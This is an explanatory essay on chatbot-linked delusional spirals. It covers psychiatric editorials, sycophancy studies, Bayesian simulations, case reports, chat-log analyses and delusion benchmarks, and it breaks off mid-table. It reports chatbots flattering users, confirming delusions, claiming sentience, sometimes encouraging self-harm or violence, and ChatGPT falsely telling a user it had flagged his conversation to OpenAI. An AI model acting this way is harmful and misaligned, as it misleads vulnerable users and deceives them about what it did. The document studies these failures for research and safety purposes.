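The most exact warning about psychosis-like episodes came from Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, he published a short editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* on whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases to report. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had tried ChatGPT himself and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for such people.

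Østergaard noted that a chatbot writes so realistically that users easily feel there is a person at the other end, while knowing that there isn't. He thought this cognitive dissonance might fuel delusions in people already inclined to them. Weizenbaum's secretary had been in the same position, with no known ill effect. Østergaard also pointed out that few users understand how a chatbot can answer so well, which leaves room for suspicion. Someone prone to paranoia may imagine a hidden operator.

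To show clinicians what to look for, he made up statements from five imaginary patients, each with a familiar type of delusion:

- **Persecution:** A foreign intelligence agency controls the chatbot and is using it to spy on the patient, who has wiped a hard disk in response.
- **Reference**, the belief that ordinary things carry a special message for oneself: The wording of the chatbot's answers contains a personal message that the patient is not allowed to reveal.
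- **Thought broadcasting:** The answers that other users receive are the patient's own thoughts, transmitted over the internet.
- **Guilt:** The patient's questions have taken the chatbot's time from people who needed it more, and have damaged it.
- **Grandeur:** After a night of corresponding with the chatbot, the patient has a hypothesis that will save the planet, and has emailed it to Al Gore.

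The first four were fairly safe predictions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the reported cases, notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* makes a similar argument, citing patients who believed they were receiving personal messages through the radio or television. Once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, some patients were bound to have delusions about them, whether or not the chatbots had made anyone ill.

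The example of a delusion of grandeur was bolder and much closer to the cases of 2025. In it, the chatbot helps to produce the belief, and the patient loses a night's sleep and then acts on the result. Østergaard later helped to write up the case of a Danish student who became convinced, during weeks of intense ChatGPT use, that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. The student contacted several politicians with his ideas.

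Østergaard was also right to focus on delusions. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist whose team analysed cases from the press, told Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the cases showed clear signs of delusional beliefs. His team found none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would suggest a more chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Press reports can't reliably rule out symptoms, but the pattern fits the editorial's title.

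The evidence on whom chatbots harm is more mixed. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the bereaved woman treated in San Francisco, who was taking medication for depression and had slept little before both of her episodes. She is the kind of person Østergaard was worried about. The Danish student, however, had no personal or family history of mental illness. He may have had an unknown predisposition, but if "prone to psychosis" includes everyone who later becomes psychotic, the phrase can't be used to predict who is at risk.

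The 2023 editorial's main omission seems to have been sycophancy. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) credits that editorial with the idea that delusions are most likely when the chatbot obligingly confirms far-fetched ideas, but Østergaard has attributed the argument about sycophancy to a second editorial, which he published in August 2025. By then, users and relatives had sent him messages describing very long conversations in which unusual ideas became false convictions. He now blamed the practice of training chatbots on user feedback, and said that someone developing a delusion needs to be guided back to reality. Barnes had made the point about feedback in 2021, though without patients in mind. The main parts of an accurate forecast therefore existed two years before the crisis, but in two literatures with little contact.

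Østergaard's 2023 editorial did not estimate how many people would be affected. He is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but calls his opinion uninteresting until someone tests the hypothesis. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that his later study of patient records could not establish causation.

| Warning | Cause | Kind of harm | People harmed | Date or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
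| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Partial: users supply the understanding | Partial: "delusion" in a loose sense | Hit: ordinary adults | Miss: none given |
| Levy, 2007 | Partial: partners that adapt to their owners | Partial: romance, seen as a benefit | Hit: ordinary adults, especially lonely ones | Partial: a date, but decades late |
| Turkle, 2011 | Partial: people love what they look after | Hit for emotional reliance | Partial: mainly children and the old | Miss: none given |
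| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Partial: humanlike conversation invites trust | Partial: over-reliance, loosely defined | Partial: vulnerable users, unspecified | Miss: none given |
| Østergaard, 2023 | Partial: realism and mystery, without flattery | Hit for delusions | Partial: people prone to psychosis | Partial: products then on sale, no figures |
| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Hit for emotional reliance: design that invites attachment | Hit for emotional reliance | Partial: users in general | Partial: the near term, no figures |
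| GPT-4o system card, 2024 | Partial: humanlike speech and memory | Hit for emotional reliance | Partial: users in general | Partial: a product then on sale, no figures |

### Why the warnings changed so little

Østergaard's editorial had few readers when it might have helped most. Dolan reports that it drew roughly 100 views a month until May 2025, and more than 1,300 in June, after journalists had found the cases. Its practical advice was for clinicians, whom Østergaard urged to get to know the technology. A developer who came across it would have found a plausible guess, one of many about new products, with no verified case behind it.

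Companies also had no legal duty to look for such guesses. Dohnány and colleagues point out that the rules for medical software do not apply to general-purpose chatbots, however many people use them for emotional support, because developers do not market them as medical products. Østergaard called the situation "the Wild West".

The companies' own warnings had little effect, and obscurity can't be the reason. Some psychiatrists blame commercial motives. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) claims that keeping users engaged has been the highest priority in programming these models, and Nina Vasan of Stanford University told Futurism that "the incentive is to keep you online". Both are outsiders' judgements, and neither shows what anyone at OpenAI or Google said when deciding on a release. The GPT-4o system card is better evidence of a conflict, because OpenAI wrote it. One sentence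 in it describes a model that remembers personal details as both "a compelling product experience" and a possible source of dependence. OpenAI would have had to give up part of what it was selling to remove the risk, and it proposed further study instead. Morrin thought that companies were only starting to listen to health professionals in August 2025, when OpenAI announced plans to make ChatGPT better at detecting distress.

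## How can a chatbot strengthen a false belief?

Barnes explained in 2021 why training on customer feedback would make AI systems flatter people, and Østergaard suggested in 2023 that conversations with chatbots might feed delusions. The usual explanation of psychosis-like episodes now combines the two ideas, with the chatbot's agreement and the user's belief reinforcing each other. Suppose a man's colleagues go to lunch without him, and he asks a chatbot whether they left him out on purpose. Preference training has inclined it to agree, so it replies that his suspicion makes sense. He treats this as a second opinion, although the reply depended on what he had typed. He then asks why they dislike him. The chatbot accepts that premise and suggests reasons, which give him more grounds for suspicion even though they all derive from his own question.

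Researchers have tested parts of this loop, mostly one at a time. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews the evidence and still treats the complete process as a hypothesis.

### Why chatbots learn to agree

Dohnány and colleagues attribute the raters' preference for agreement to common human biases. People favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), reason towards comforting conclusions (motivated reasoning) and seek out like-minded people.

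*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested whether ratings reward agreement, using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people had picked the more helpful of two replies. The researchers described each pair by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's views, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice with the others held constant. Replies that matched the user's beliefs were somewhat more likely to be picked, but so were truthful ones.

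More recent work suggests the effect is less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three such datasets and takes into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Human ratings therefore push towards agreement only in some cases, depending on the subject, the claim, how open the user seems and how the raters did their work.

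Even a small preference for agreement in people's ratings can still matter, because training keeps adjusting a model towards whatever scores higher. A model might also learn to agree with users in cases where they are right, then do the same when they are wrong. The ratings data can't show how often this happens, because they only record what people reward.

Making a chatbot friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy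 theories and medicine.

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user added a mistaken guess, for example that the capital of France was London, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), most models asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack will call the idea a hoax, while a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

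Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, which makes warmth the likely cause of the errors. With one exception, the warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who looked only at those scores would probably not have noticed a change.

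### How agreement changes the user's mind

Someone's agreement is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, as is the case with a friend who sometimes says no. A chatbot that endorses whatever the user suggests would agree either way, so its agreement should not change the user's confidence. But a user who thinks the chatbot is an impartial adviser will become more confident each time it agrees.

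*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how often chatbots agree with people and how that agreement affects them. The researchers first gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did this 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had judged every one of these users to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

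Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives the difference in points between those who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones.

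| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | Warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel | 801 | Reply presented as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. This also supports the first step of the loop, because people who prefer such replies will reward them when they act as raters.

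The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them surer. The effect was smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use.

Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement either. Warmth therefore seems to matter because training a chatbot to be warm makes it agree more often, not because friendly agreement is more convincing. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, and many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest" even though the chatbots were only repeating the participants' own views.

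Neither study examined psychosis. Cheng and colleagues measured opinions about everyday quarrels after a single exchange, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without human users. Together, the studies make it plausible that chatbots agree too readily and that this agreement makes people more certain. They don't show how strong this effect could become over weeks of conversation.

The feedback loop requires the chatbot to agree more as the user becomes more certain. Augustin and colleagues cite evidence that models seem to agree more when users express a belief with more certainty and in the first person. A chatbot is therefore likely to challenge a user less once they have moved from "could it be that" to "I know that", which is when a challenge would be most useful.

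### What long conversations and memory add

A chatbot will continue for as long as the user keeps typing, whereas a human listener eventually gets tired or irritated, or changes the subject. The chatbot starts a conversation in the role of a polite assistant, but users can steer it into a quite different role, sometimes without realising. Augustin and colleagues describe two tendencies, besides sycophancy, that strengthen the loop in long conversations.

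Chatbots pick up the user's way of speaking. In a study of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot adapted its language strongly to the user's first message, while users adapted more gradually to the chatbot's. People who talk alike usually find it easier to trust each other, and users may also find it easier to trust a chatbot that talks like them, though nobody has shown that a closer match makes delusions more likely.

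Chatbots also add to a user's beliefs by drawing on the user's own ideas and history. If the man who missed lunch had once complained about losing a promotion, a memory feature could bring this up again, and the chatbot might connect the two events. That would give him a motive for his colleagues' behaviour, which mere agreement would not, and the motive would fit his life closely because he supplied the details.

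Chatbots sometimes object to a false belief, but Dohnány and colleagues point out that they tend to give in too readily when challenged, and that a dissatisfied user can issue new instructions or start a new conversation. Even a chatbot that disagreed fairly often could therefore confirm the belief if the user kept only the conversations in which it agreed.

### Can the loop mislead a rational user?

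It is tempting to blame the victims' poor reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who always revises beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence justifies, given what she assumes about its source. They simulated conversations between such a user and a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and the user starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

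1. The user states one of the two views, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot obtains two facts, such as two headlines from the day's news. Each has a probability of 3/5 of pointing towards the truth and 2/5 of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply passes on either of the two at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, even a false claim. The parameter π is the probability that a reply is sycophantic.
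4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the odds on a view by the probability of the reported fact if that view is true, divided by its probability if the view is false.

With these numbers, a fact that supports a view multiplies the view's odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, and a fact against it divides them by 1.5. The user assumes every reply is impartial, but the chatbot has no preference for either view and only validates her latest statement.

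Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds. A user who starts at even odds needs 12 more facts for the view than against it to get there, since 1.5 to the 12th power is about 130. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was always impartial; by calculation, bad luck alone produces them in less than 1% of conversations. The rate was significantly higher when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. In that case the replies contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of whichever view she happened to express first.

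To separate the effect of flattery from that of inaccuracy, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of what the user said. This chatbot also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero, because random errors partly cancel out, while sycophantic errors all support the belief the user already leans towards.

### How true facts can mislead

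One remedy would be to stop chatbots from inventing things. To test this, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that reports only true facts but can choose which of its two facts to pass on. In an example using their numbers, a user thinks there is a 20% chance that vaccines are dangerous and keeps asking about this worry. An impartial chatbot will report a fact that supports the worry in 40% of its replies. A chatbot that chooses facts to support her worry can do so whenever at least one of the two fits, and the chance of that is 1 − (3/5 × 3/5), or 64%. The table shows how her belief would change in a typical conversation.

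| Replies | Impartial: facts for and against | Her belief in the danger | Selective: facts for and against | Her belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% | none | 20% |
| 25 | 10 and 15 | 3% | 16 and 9 | 81% |
| 50 | 20 and 30 | 0.4% | 32 and 18 | 99% |

After 50 true statements from the chatbot, she is nearly certain of something false. She calculated correctly, and her only mistake was to assume that the chatbot hadn't selected which facts to tell her.

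In the full simulation, restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, and the rate still rose with π. The restriction helped because true facts support the true view more often. The selective chatbot can find support for the user's view 84% of the time when she states the true one, compared with 64% when she states the false one. If every reply is selective, the conversation will on average move her towards the truth as long as she is less than about 71% sure of the false view. Most users who start out undecided will therefore end up right. But an unlucky run of early facts can push some of them above 71%, and from then on the chatbot's selection tends to strengthen their false belief.

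Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues simulated someone who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often, and who estimates the rate as they talk. If it agrees with nearly everything, she soon notices and stops giving weight to its replies. If it flatters her in 10% to 50% of its replies, it is informative often enough that she would be wrong to ignore it, but she can't tell which replies are honest. In this range, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Economists have found, similarly, that a prosecutor who can choose how to investigate may win more convictions even if the judge knows exactly how he chooses.

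The remaining risk is small for each warned user. When someone who understands her source and reasons correctly is 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. A warned user who starts undecided therefore can't spiral in much more than 1% of conversations, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy she considered possible. But Chandra and colleagues point out that because chatbots have so many users, even a very slight increase in the rate of spiraling can be dangerous.

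Using both remedies together kept the rate low, but again it stayed above that of an impartial chatbot. For warned users, the factual chatbot was more misleading than the one that invented claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths look too much like an honest sample for the user to detect the selection. Real users may also fail to act on a suspicion. Allan Brooks and an accountant named Eugene Torres both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling.

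The simulation is a less convincing model of the strangest cases. The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas most people can ask a friend, and Brooks recovered partly by asking a second chatbot. She also starts out undecided. Lowering her starting belief reduced the number of spirals without changing the overall pattern, but beliefs such as the mechanic's, that he was the spark bearer, start with a probability near zero. A user who gave an idea one chance in a million would need 46 more facts for it than against to become 99% sure, and under the simulation's rules she would hardly ever mention it. She might reach that belief through a series of smaller ones, each plausible given the one before, but the simulation includes only one question.

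### The psychiatric account

Chandra and colleagues gave their user no psychological weaknesses, to show that the loop doesn't need any. Dohnány and colleagues describe much the same loop, which they call bidirectional belief amplification, but include such weaknesses. People with psychosis tend to jump to conclusions, forming confident beliefs on very little evidence. In the vaccine example, someone who lets each fact triple the odds would need only 5 more facts for a view than against it to go from even odds to 99%, instead of 12.

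Isolation makes this worse. A chatbot can't reject a socially anxious person, who may come to prefer it to other people and so lose the chance to see how they react to an odd idea. Dohnány and colleagues also suspect that users who feel close to a chatbot are less sceptical of it, though they say direct evidence is limited. In one experiment on general knowledge, people changed their minds more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. This agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found about objectivity, and suggests that a chatbot may mislead users even if they don't love it or believe it is alive.

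Dohnány and colleagues tested whether paranoia can spread in both directions between a chatbot and its user by having copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot instructed to respond in one of six ways, from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Another copy scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot.

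No human took part, and the same model played both roles, so the result may only show how GPT-4o-mini tends to continue a suspicious dialogue. The researchers also told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. The simulation shows that an ordinary chatbot model can be drawn further into a user's suspicions, but it can't show that a person would be.

Dohnány and colleagues compare the extreme form of the loop to *folie à deux*. Augustin and colleagues accept this only as a metaphor. In the classic condition, a dominant person passes an existing delusion on to someone close. A chatbot has no delusion to pass on and does not share a social world with the user. In the recent cases, the belief seems to take shape during the conversation. Augustin and colleagues still think the comparison correctly shows that a belief can drift a long way when nobody pushes back.

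### Do delusions respond to evidence at all?

A delusion is by definition a belief that does not yield to evidence, yet all of these accounts assume that evidence, or something that looks like evidence to the user, changes the belief. It seems odd to suppose that a chatbot argued a patient into a belief that nobody can argue the patient out of. Chandra and colleagues' user can be corrected as easily as she can be misled, since a dozen facts on the other side would take her from 99% confidence back to roughly even odds. A tendency to jump to conclusions doesn't explain why a delusion persists, because someone who gives too much weight to new facts should also drop beliefs quickly.

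A belief may form in one way and persist in another. Someone might reach a false conclusion by fairly ordinary reasoning from bad evidence, and only later, perhaps after several nights without sleep, hold it so firmly that no argument can change their mind. A belief can also look fixed because the chatbot keeps giving new reasons for it. If a wife gives her husband three good reasons to doubt his discovery and he goes back to a chatbot that gives him five in its favour, she will conclude that evidence doesn't affect him, when he is in fact weighing her reasons along with the chatbot's.

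Augustin and colleagues distinguish between people who already have a psychotic illness and people who were previously healthy. In people who are already ill, a chatbot may amplify the existing process, and explaining this requires theories of psychosis. For previously healthy people, they think conspiracy beliefs and cult recruitment are better comparisons, since these also depend on social influence and the absence of anyone who disagrees. The Bayesian simulation could reasonably describe some previously healthy people but be of little use for understanding schizophrenia.

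The two kinds of case should look different once the conversations stop. Someone misled by a chatbot's selected evidence will probably start to doubt when they see good evidence against the belief, as Brooks did. Someone with a clinical delusion will probably keep believing, and may need treatment before evidence makes a difference. Most reported cases include neither a structured psychiatric assessment nor any follow-up, so it is often impossible to tell which kind they were.

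## What do case reports and chat logs show?

To check the feedback loop against a real episode, a psychiatrist needs both the chat log and an examination of the user. The log shows whether the chatbot agreed with the belief before it became fixed, and the examination helps to distinguish an ill person from a misled one. At least two published cases include both. The rest of the evidence consists of press reports, chat logs without a diagnosis, simulated conversations, and accounts from users, relatives and lawyers.

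### Two patients

UCSF doctors treated a 26-year-old woman who was a medical professional. Pierre and colleagues report that she had worked with language models and understood how they function. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but had no history of psychosis or mania.

A woman with a 36-hour sleep deficit from being on call began using GPT-4o, at first for ordinary tasks. She then tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left her an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night, giving the chatbot details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that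 "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

The doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her earlier medicines, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she now called Alfred. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She returned to hospital for three days.

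Doctors are more confident that a drug causes a reaction if the reaction stops when they withdraw the drug and returns when they restart it. Her relapse looks similar, but the sleeplessness, the stimulant and the chatbot use all returned together, and she was no longer taking the antipsychotic. ChatGPT had also switched her to GPT-5 by then, and she relapsed even though she found it "much harder to manipulate". The log shows that the chatbot encouraged her belief before she entered hospital, but not whether she would have stayed well without it.

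Her illness also developed unusually fast. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether these episodes should have their own diagnosis, describes the typical case as a gradual drift that begins with everyday use. That description fits the Danish student, whose case Østergaard helped to write up, much better than it fits her.

The student was in his twenties, drank a little alcohol, and used no other drugs or medication. He was under strain because he was finishing a master's thesis and both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that the chatbot knew him. Over the following weeks, he and the chatbot developed a story about a secret resistance movement called "the Herd". ChatGPT linked his thoughts to events in the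 news and urged him not to share those thoughts with people who would not understand. He eventually spent two days wandering around the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave.

The patient mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but the staff did not ask more about it. About six months after leaving, he read a newspaper article about American cases and contacted its author. His psychiatrist read the conversations only after that, and then settled on a diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Hospital notes may therefore omit a chatbot's role in other cases too.

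He kept writing to ChatGPT while in hospital, and it kept confirming his beliefs. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Even so, three weeks after discharge he had no delusions, and seven months after discharge he was well and working full-time. Manic episodes usually end in time, and the chatbot's agreement was not enough to keep his delusions going.

Østergaard and the treating psychiatrist agree with the patient that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, though they concede that nobody can know this. The evidence for a causal role is stronger than in the San Francisco case because his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, so lack of sleep explains less of his illness. But a first manic episode often comes at about his age, and many people who have one have no family history.

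Other patients had more obvious risk factors. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which collects real cases to build simulated users, includes a 41-year-old man who developed delusions about AI after using it for long periods at work. He had previously become psychotic after taking steroids and cannabis, and before this episode he had been taking hormones and hardly sleeping.

### Cases collected from the press

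After seeing patients whose chatbots confirmed their delusions, Morrin and his team reviewed cases reported in the press and published the review in *Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of the review identified 17 possible cases. The recurring themes matched the types listed in *If Anyone Builds It*, from messianic missions to romantic attachment.

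Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* quotes the review's cautious conclusion that chatbots "might validate or amplify" delusional content, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis. A set of press reports can reveal themes that a single clinic would miss, but journalists prefer striking stories, so a man who believes he has awakened a god is more likely to appear in a newspaper than one who has become quietly suspicious of his neighbours.

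### What the chat logs contain

Chat logs show what the user and the chatbot wrote, whereas patients and relatives rely on memory. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some had answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

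The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model then read every message, along with the three before it, and gave each code a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted the message. For most codes, the researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match.

| What the message did | How often |
|---|---|
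| Chatbot ascribed great significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had written | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed that other people admired the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

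These percentages are approximate. On a sample of 560 coding decisions, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

Moore and colleagues report in one passage that over 70% of chatbot messages contained some form of sycophancy, and in another that over 80% did. Both figures may overstate how much the chatbots flattered people, because the category includes messages that, like ELIZA's replies, summarized what the user had just written. The figure for messages that ascribed great significance to users or their ideas is better evidence of flattery. In one example, a chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

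Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Some users wrote ritual messages to preserve their chatbot's personality between conversations, and many feared that the company would erase it. One user started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

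After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user that their ideas were very significant. Such messages may keep people talking, or users who are already deeply involved may talk for longer and draw more declarations of love from the chatbot. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too, which suggests that it often followed the user's lead.

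Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. One participant died by suicide. When users wrote about violence against others, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, but that is probably the figure for discouragement.) These failures are serious even if they are rare among users in general, because the people receiving these replies were in distress.

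### The Brooks transcript

Unlike percentages, a complete transcript can show how a conversation developed. Allan Brooks, the man who recovered partly by consulting a second chatbot, gave his transcript to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Brooks is a father and small-business owner from the Toronto area with no history of mental illness. He started by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had found a world-changing mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. According to Fortune (2025), his paranoia lasted about three weeks.

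Nolan (2025), in Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that Brooks's conversation ran to a million words over 300 hours. That averages roughly 14 hours a day, which leaves little time for sleep or for talking to anyone who might have disagreed. Brooks did test the claim, but he did so by asking the chatbot that had made it. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in a review of cases for a psychiatry podcast, note that he repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it was just hyping him up, and that it assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real.

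Adler found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, a claim most users could not have checked for themselves. A user who believes it may think that someone at the company is dealing with the problem and be less likely to look for help elsewhere.

Adler left OpenAI with a public warning that AI companies were moving too fast, so he is not a neutral observer. But his main findings are about what the chatbot wrote, and other readers of the transcript can check them. The transcript can't show whether Brooks has an undiagnosed mental disorder, as he later worried he might.

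### Have newer models improved?

Most of these logs come from GPT-4o, so they can't show how newer chatbots behave. Researchers study that with multi-turn tests, in which they give a model a long conversation and score its replies.

In September 2025, Au Yeung and colleagues published psychosis-bench, one of the first tests of how chatbots respond to delusions. A clinician wrote 16 conversations of 12 user messages each. In each conversation, the user moves from ordinary loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the conversations and hides them behind harmless-looking requests in the rest. A language model scored each chatbot reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it only carried on the conversation and 2 if it confirmed or developed the delusion.

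The eight models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with 1.34. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help. Overall, the models did worse when users expressed their delusions less openly, so a company that tests only with open statements will probably overestimate how safe its chatbot is.

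Au Yeung told Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, that Claude's lead did not surprise him, and he attributed it to the developer's research on safety and sycophancy. His test can't confirm that explanation. It also used user messages fixed in advance, so the simulated user went on to the next stage of the delusion even after an excellent reply. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a longer test of the same kind, with 30 messages sent on successive days. Claude Opus 4.1 ended that conversation at the last message instead of replying.

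In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with a conspiracy theory, a delusion or a pseudoscientific idea. This simulated user exchanged 20 messages with GPT-4o or GPT-5, reacting to the chatbot's replies. Researchers usually run such tests through an API, which lets programmers send text to a model without using the company's website. Kirgis and colleagues did this for half of their 56 conversations. For the other half, research assistants copied the messages by hand into the ChatGPT website, which is much closer to what ordinary users see.

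On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, support for delusions and bad advice. GPT-4o referred users to outside help most often near the beginning of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation got worse. But GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply. It could also lose track of what was real, carrying on approvingly when a simulated user claimed to be typing from an ambulance and then from a hospital.

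GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. An earlier API test of GPT-5, in August 2025, had found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model had the same name. The sample was small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but differences this large mean that a score for a named model may not apply to the product people use.

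*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of a simulated user. The researchers took 589 passages from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. The table shows how often the chatbot endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience, misrepresented its abilities or brought up mystical themes, and how often it helped or encouraged a user to harm themselves or others. Both measures cover passages that the researchers chose for the behaviour in question.

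| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Help with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 11.7% |
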